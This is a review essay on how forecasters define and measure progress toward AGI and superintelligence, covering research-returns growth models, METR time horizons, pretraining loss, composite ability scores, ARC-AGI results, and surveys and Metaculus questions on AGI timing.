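The simple version of r treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

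He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

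His central estimate of r is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. If efficiency determines the pace of progress, an r of 1.07 means that a 12-month doubling would be followed by doublings of 11.5 and 11 months, a speedup too small to look like an explosion at first. At the bottom of the efficiency range, the next two doublings would take 28 and 65 months, and at the top they would take about 8 and 5.

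An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. I think his more useful finding is that the speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so showing that r is above 1 for both kinds of progress wouldn't answer the compute objection.

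### Milestones for automated research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, describes progress by the jobs that AI can take over. Its earlier forecasts included an automated coder, which could do all the coding at an AI company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its latest forecast, focuses on two later milestones.

A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at nearly all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, all the forecasters in the group expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before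 2028.

Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by that date had been less than 4%.

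Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also depends partly on a scale of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as roughly double the earlier rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Gaining twice as many points a year is twice as much progress only if each point represents the same increase in capability at every level of the index.

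The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is clever because it replaces a measure of research ability with a choice between two workforces. But the choice is hypothetical, and managers at different companies might answer differently. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is coarse again, since "virtually all tasks" is as vague here as in DeepMind's definition of ASI. But it sets a much lower bar, because it compares the AI with individual experts rather than a whole research field.

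### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizons measure more directly what AI can do. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

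GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained why the measure uses task length instead of difficulty. Models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they often failed at slightly harder versions of booking a flight. METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the ability to carry out a long series of actions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that solving a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two two-digit numbers, but may take no longer for people who know how to do it. Rein agreed that this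 was an important question and that measuring time leaves out some kinds of difficulty.

The trend has been remarkably steady, but its slope depends on the period:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

These figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks in January. The revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable, and several newer models have no published horizon on them.

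The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. This might happen if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

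### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, or equivalently a good compressor, on a very large body of data. He proposes prediction as a measure that AI companies could share.

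Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model takes the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words or word fragments in the text. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 1.39, 1/2 gives 0.69, and 1 gives 0.

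OpenAI tested 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. This means the geometric mean probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

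Anyone with the models and the code could repeat this calculation without having an opinion about intelligence. Explaining why the loss fell faster is harder. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research progress at once. If so, much of the acceleration comes from accumulated progress that the company can release only once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's explanation quite well.

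The measurements may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for changes in how the models split text into fragments. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small.

A bigger problem is that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*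 that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage.

The loss started falling faster, but METR found no matching break in two capability indices. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. A model can do better on benchmarks by reasoning for longer, even if it is no better at predicting the next word. Loss and benchmark scores can therefore point to different dates for when AI progress sped up, and a forecaster needs some idea of what matters about AI to choose between them.

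### From the proxy to superintelligence

All of these trends can continue without anyone defining intelligence. But someone using them to forecast superintelligence has to specify what level of the proxy would correspond to being far better than humans across virtually all domains.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows where the problem arises in the growth models. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency is that the product of three numbers is above 1: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%.

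The choice of capability scale cancels out of this calculation. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises research effort by 0.5%. Effort then rises by 1%. On a different scale, the same improvement might count as 4%, but each 1% would then raise effort by only 0.25%, so effort would still rise by 1%.

The scale doesn't cancel out of the condition for capabilities themselves to accelerate. That condition has an additional term for how the link between efficiency and capabilities changes as efficiency grows, and the term depends on the scale. The growth models can therefore predict what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" without a measure of intelligence, but predicting an intelligence explosion requires one.

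Forecasts from time horizons face a similar difficulty. Genewein and colleagues expect an ASI to outdo a ten-year project by tens of thousands of experts. Suppose the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling every 129 days. If the project counts as a ten-year task, or about 20,000 working hours, the horizon reaches that length in late 2029. If we count all the work of 20,000 experts, or 200,000 person-years, it does so in late 2034.

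METR's definition doesn't determine which date is right. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily split them up. Only some of a research field's work can be split up this way, so the forecaster would have to decide how much of it forms one long task. That decision changes the forecast by about five years.

Both dates also rest on the assumption that skill at software carries over to everything else. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI system could therefore have a horizon of a year on software tasks but only hours or days on other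 tasks.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' weakness at it matters even to forecasters who care only about automating that research.

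There isn't even a rough way to convert pretraining loss into capabilities. After OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster can extrapolate the loss curve, but can't identify the level of loss at which superintelligence begins.

### Proxies that favour one route

A proxy can also make one route look more likely simply because it measures progress on that route. Pretraining loss is a natural measure of progress from scaling, since larger models trained on more data usually predict better. But it shows almost none of the gains from reinforcement learning, and adding a million copies of a model doesn't change it. A forecaster who relied on loss would probably have concluded that OpenAI made little progress between 2023 and late 2025.

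Time horizons capture progress from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but they aren't well suited to measuring large groups of agents. METR excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it, which is the kind of work a large group can do quickly. So such groups could become much more useful to a company without completing longer tasks in METR's sense.

The growth models based on r have a different bias. Many of them start after AI has fully automated AI research, so they assume that the hardest part of the recursive route has already been completed. Tadepalli's version partly avoids this by estimating how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, but it still leaves out any breakthrough that would change the trend. A new paradigm might at first perform worse than current methods on every existing task, as young technologies often do, and none of these proxies would indicate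 its potential.

Even similar proxies can show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of AI capabilities and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, rose linearly. Models get only five attempts at each of these problems and can't use external tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. A forecaster who relied on only one of the four measures could have missed the acceleration or assumed that it applied to every capability.

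## Scoring how general an AI system is

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single proxy can test AI systems on many abilities and combine the results into one score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose one of the best-known scores of this kind in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

### Ten abilities from psychology

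Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results correlate. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The list has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
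|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so testers can write new questions if a company has trained its models on the old ones. But testers have to use their own judgement, so two of them may arrive at different totals.

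GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The score shows only the low points of this profile because no ability can earn more than 10 points. A model gets no extra points, for example, for handling more languages than any human can.

The zero for memory storage means that neither model could keep what it learned from recent experience. AI companies often work around this by giving a model a very long context (the amount of text it can take in at once), so that it can reread a whole codebase instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one takes a lot of computing power and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

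GPT-5's score of 57% is weak evidence about today's best models, which are more than a year newer. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would score higher when running as an agent, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100%. He also suspects that a system that scored 100% might still fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

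### Different totals from the same abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points for each ability, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way of adding up. He writes each ability as a number s between 0 and 1 and combines the ten with a power mean:

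M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Suppose a system has only two abilities and scores 1 and 0.25 on them. Its ordinary average is 0.625, its geometric mean is 0.5 and its harmonic mean is 0.4. A system that scored 0.625 on both would get 0.625 from all three.

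Fourati's version of the GPT-5 scores has an ordinary average of 58%, one point higher than the published total. Their geometric mean is 16% and their harmonic mean is practically zero. His summary measure, which averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24%.

The 16% depends heavily on a technical choice. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001. The other nine published scores multiply to about 0.00726, so the geometric mean is

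(0.00726 × floor)^(1/10)

and other floors give very different answers:

| Floor in place of zero | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 24% |
| 0.000001 | 15% |
| 0.000000001 | 8% |

(Fourati gets 16% instead of 15% because his scores are slightly higher.) With a floor of 0.01, his summary measure also rises, from 24% to about 36%. He describes the floor as the lowest ability that the tests can detect. But Hendrycks and colleagues report whole points out of ten, so a zero could mean no memory or very poor memory, and the data give no reason to set the floor at a millionth rather than a hundredth.

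Fourati is probably right that extensive knowledge can't replace memory, but his measures would give a strange picture of progress. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% with no other changes. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean, on the published scores, would jump from 15% to 54%. A forecaster who plotted the geometric mean would see long stagnation and then a sudden leap, caused by one moderate improvement.

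As evidence for the 24%, Fourati says it is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, of about 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. For GPT-4, he compares his 7% with a score of about 6% on a different benchmark. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability, and with so many benchmarks available it isn't hard to find one that gives a similar number.

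### Levels instead of a total

As Todd explains, *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them, instead of adding up its abilities. It compares the system's performance with that of skilled people. Across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th, and a superintelligent system outperforms everyone.

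Genewein and colleagues say that their AGI, which matches the median human, corresponds to the "competent" level. But that level is defined by the median skilled person, which is a much higher standard in fields such as AI research. An AGI that had to meet this standard could start improving AI as soon as it arrived, if AI research was among the tasks it had to do well.

Levels rank systems but don't measure the distances between them, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up. They also leave the problem of uneven abilities unsolved, since someone has to decide how many weak spots a "competent" system may have. Genewein and colleagues, citing later work by Morris, expect real systems to have jagged profiles even if an ideal measure such as the Legg-Hutter score would rise smoothly with computing power.

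### Learning a new skill efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that his field switches between treating intelligence as success at particular tasks and as the ability to adapt to new ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) compares these two ideas with accumulated knowledge and flexible reasoning in humans. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests focus on the ability to adapt. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

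The tests consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple games without instructions, in which players have to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the median person who completed the same level.

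This version remained difficult for AI systems for about half a year. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the other, it can use OpenAI's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations.

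OpenAI had found in July that these features mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The model also lost access to its earliest moves once the record became too long. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

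Memory affected Astra's scores far more than reasoning effort did. In the standard set-up, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, and did worse with low effort than with none. With the memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. The gap between set-ups remains in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the memory features and 70.3% without them, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2%.

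The right figure depends on the question. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage the games in the standard set-up, which also treats every company's models alike. Someone forecasting what AI will do in the world should probably use the higher figure, since companies deploy their models with these features switched on. Testers face a similar decision with the ten-ability score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists memory conditions among the choices its definition leaves to the tester, and GPT-5 might have scored above zero if stored notes had counted as memory.

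"As efficiently as a human" also depends on what is measured. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. The comparison looks different in energy or money. A full run with the memory features cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

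The rise from 0.43% to 99.9% also doesn't measure how fast general intelligence is growing. Part of the rise comes from the change of set-up. More importantly, ARC Prize looks for tasks that current AI can't do, then designs harder ones when AI masters them. Scores on each new version therefore start near zero and end near 100%, however fast AI is improving in general. Faisal reports that a fourth version, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

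### Evidence for one general ability

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single general factor, g. If AI models showed the same pattern, a single score would lose much less information, and the weight given to each task would matter less.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. A forecaster who knows how much compute went into a model can therefore make a reasonable guess about its results on many tests.

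A correlation across models doesn't show that each model has a single underlying ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models may likewise improve at law and chemistry together because developers train larger models on more of both. If a developer trained a model only on chemistry, the correlation could disappear. A better test would be to compare models trained with the same amount of compute and data, and check whether those that are better at one thing are still better at everything else.

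Benchmark stitching, a method from Ho and colleagues (2025), puts the idea of a single ability to practical use. It places models and tests on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. In a simplified version, a model with capability C has a score of

1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

on a test of difficulty D. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and model A scores 88% on it. A's capability is then 2. If A scores only 12% on a new test, the new test has a difficulty of 4, and a model B that scores 50% on the new test has a capability of 4. On the old test the two models would have looked much closer, at 88% and 98%.

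Genewein and colleagues call this a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities, and it does help with tests that have become too easy. But the method assumes that one number per model is enough, so the number is evidence for a general ability only to the extent that it predicts results on tests that weren't used to calculate it. The curve also determines what a point on the scale means, much as the formula for Elo ratings does in chess.

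The ARC-AGI results from autumn 2026, which ARC Prize lists by model, show how this might go wrong:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Gemini 4 Argon and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first test but very differently on the third. Some of that gap comes from the set-up, but Argon scored 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even under standard conditions. A single ability could explain the gap if the third test is much harder and small differences in ability have large effects on its scores, but it can't explain why Inkling beats DeepSeek on the first two tests and loses on the third. That reversal is only a few percentage points and could be chance.

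The common factor is probably strong enough to make a combined index useful for comparing models from different years. The evidence that this factor is what would grow rapidly in an intelligence explosion is much weaker, particularly for future systems, whose developers might train them quite differently.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any single score is arbitrary. To calculate one, someone has to divide mental life into types of task, give each type a weight and choose a formula to combine them. For every such scoring model, there will be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Fourati's reanalysis, for example, lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% without any new tests.

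They accept that general intelligence exists. They see it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree in a huge number of respects. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make. A bizarre failure therefore doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. Likewise, a high IQ score doesn't prove that a model can do anything except IQ tests.

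This objection doesn't affect every comparison. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its overall score is at least as high with any weights and any of Fourati's means. But the size of the improvement depends on the weights. GPT-5 would lead by 70 percentage points if reasoning had all the weight, and the two would tie if speed had all the weight.

The definition of superintelligence also mostly avoids the problem of weights. A system far better than humans in every domain scores higher than they do however we weight the domains, although we would still have to list the domains. Weights matter more for human-level AGI, because a system that is better than people at half of all tasks and worse at the other half could qualify or not depending on the weights.

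Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that superintelligence in this sense is likely. They expect people to stay better at some things as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI might become extremely powerful without ever passing through a stage of humanlike abilities, and that anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could be caught off guard. This concern seems sensible, but the prediction about lasting human strengths is less secure, given how quickly Astra overtook people in the efficiency that ARC Prize had expected to remain a human advantage.

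Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure a model's generality rather than its intelligence. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that the two often order models differently. Voters may also care about tone and style, so this doesn't show which is the better measure of ability. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators needn't assume an underlying trait called intelligence or a fixed set of tasks that reveals it. They consider it enough to measure how well a model performs on average across a broad and changing range of tasks, and how its success falls as tasks get harder.

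An average still needs weights, in this case the probability of each task, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to it as well. The measure of generality that Dhar and colleagues take from earlier work is also awkward for forecasting. It is 1/S, where S² is

∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is the difficulty of a task, ψ(h) is the model's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. A small S means that a model reliably solves easy tasks and consistently fails harder ones. A model that always succeeds up to difficulty 1 and never beyond it has a generality of about 3.5. If the cutoff is difficulty 10 instead, generality is only 0.11, although the second model can do everything the first can and far more. The score measures consistency, so a forecaster who used it would need a separate measure of capability.

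### Gaps, trends and the top of the scale

A profile can be more useful to a forecaster than a total. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, it would reach 100% around the beginning of 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve over this period. If that continued, the total could never go above 77%, even with full marks for everything else.

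The gaps also raise questions about routes to superintelligence. The memory storage score stayed at zero while OpenAI's improvements raised the reasoning score from 0 to 7, which is some reason to think that scaling alone won't fix memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that better ways of saving and summarising a model's own reasoning might instead be enough for many purposes. GPT-5's zero shows a weakness, but not whether the remedy is a new paradigm, a modest addition to current methods or a workaround.

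Some gaps in ability don't matter for some routes to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as AI that can do all AI research and development without human input, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. A model loses points for a poor sense of rhythm or slow reactions, but neither would stop it from designing a better training method. So recursive self-improvement could be close even if a model's total score is low.

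A scale anchored to human performance can't measure further progress once AI passes humans. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in 2025, because the tests go no further than calculus. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge has since worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for over a century and a half. On the ten-ability score, Claude still can't get a higher mark for mathematics than GPT-5. Similarly, a model that needed half as many actions as Astra in ARC-AGI-3 could barely improve on 99.9%.

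The human level on these scales isn't very precise either. Full marks on the ten abilities require mastering everything in the tests, which many well-educated adults haven't done. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

DeepMind calls the difficulty of assessing systems that are better than people the evaluation problem. It is serious for the routes from AGI to ASI because they lie entirely above human level. Benchmark stitching can extend the scale upwards for as long as somebody can write harder tests and mark the answers. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no human could have found, and in chess, programs can play one another. Nobody has a comparable test for running a company or judging a philosophical argument. Forecasters will therefore have the best evidence of superhuman ability in the fields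 where answers are easiest to check, and may be tempted to assume that AI is just as far ahead in other fields.

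## Setting a threshold for dated forecasts

Forecasters who use coarse descriptions, proxies or test scores can put off deciding exactly what would count as AGI or superintelligence until they name a date. Then they need to decide, because somebody will eventually have to say whether they were right. Companies have the same problem if they sign a contract under which the arrival of AGI ends one side's rights.

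### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. The results, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), are now too old to be a good guide to when AI will reach human level, but they still show how much wording can affect a forecast date.

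Grace and colleagues described human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

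| Description | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines better at every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. This is inconsistent with the fact that occupations consist of tasks, since machines that could do every task better than humans should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The first survey in the series, in 2016, had a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years of that survey, by about 2138, and of high-level machine intelligence by 2061.

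Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. In the question about tasks, but not the one about occupations, they told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had respondents name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have led respondents to give later dates. Some respondents may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks don't, or may have estimated when employers would adopt AI, despite instructions not to.

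If physical work explains the gap, respondents took the two wordings to describe different events, and both dates could be right. A more precise definition would then solve the problem. If the list of jobs explains the gap, respondents gave different dates for the same event, and a better definition wouldn't help.

The survey also shows that dates can shift when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and asked the rest when it would reach certain probabilities. The date for a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second.

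Narrower milestones are easier to judge. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. About three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. Mathematicians can judge a proof like this without defining general intelligence.

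### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the conditions for settling a question before people forecast on it. Two of its questions are about AGI. The one with easier conditions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020). Seven months later, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set harder conditions, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces. Both questions require a single system to pass every test.

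| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to unmask the AI |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, and the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on average across a wide range of subjects, and a coding test |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |
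| Median forecast, October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Median forecast, mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

(A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out what is too big.)

Both questions were still open in mid-2026, although AI had nearly met the conditions of the weaker one. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February the AI commentator Ethan Mollick counted three of that question's four tests as passed. GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the video game. A strict judge might not accept the SAT result, because the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, and outsiders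 can't check how many.

The median forecast for the weaker question moved slightly later even as AI improved enormously. One possible reason is that the question requires an AI to play a video game from 1984 under the stated rules, and AI companies have little to gain from running that test. The forecast would then depend partly on whether anyone runs it. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by asking what would be feasible, but their question would be harder to settle because nobody can observe feasibility directly.

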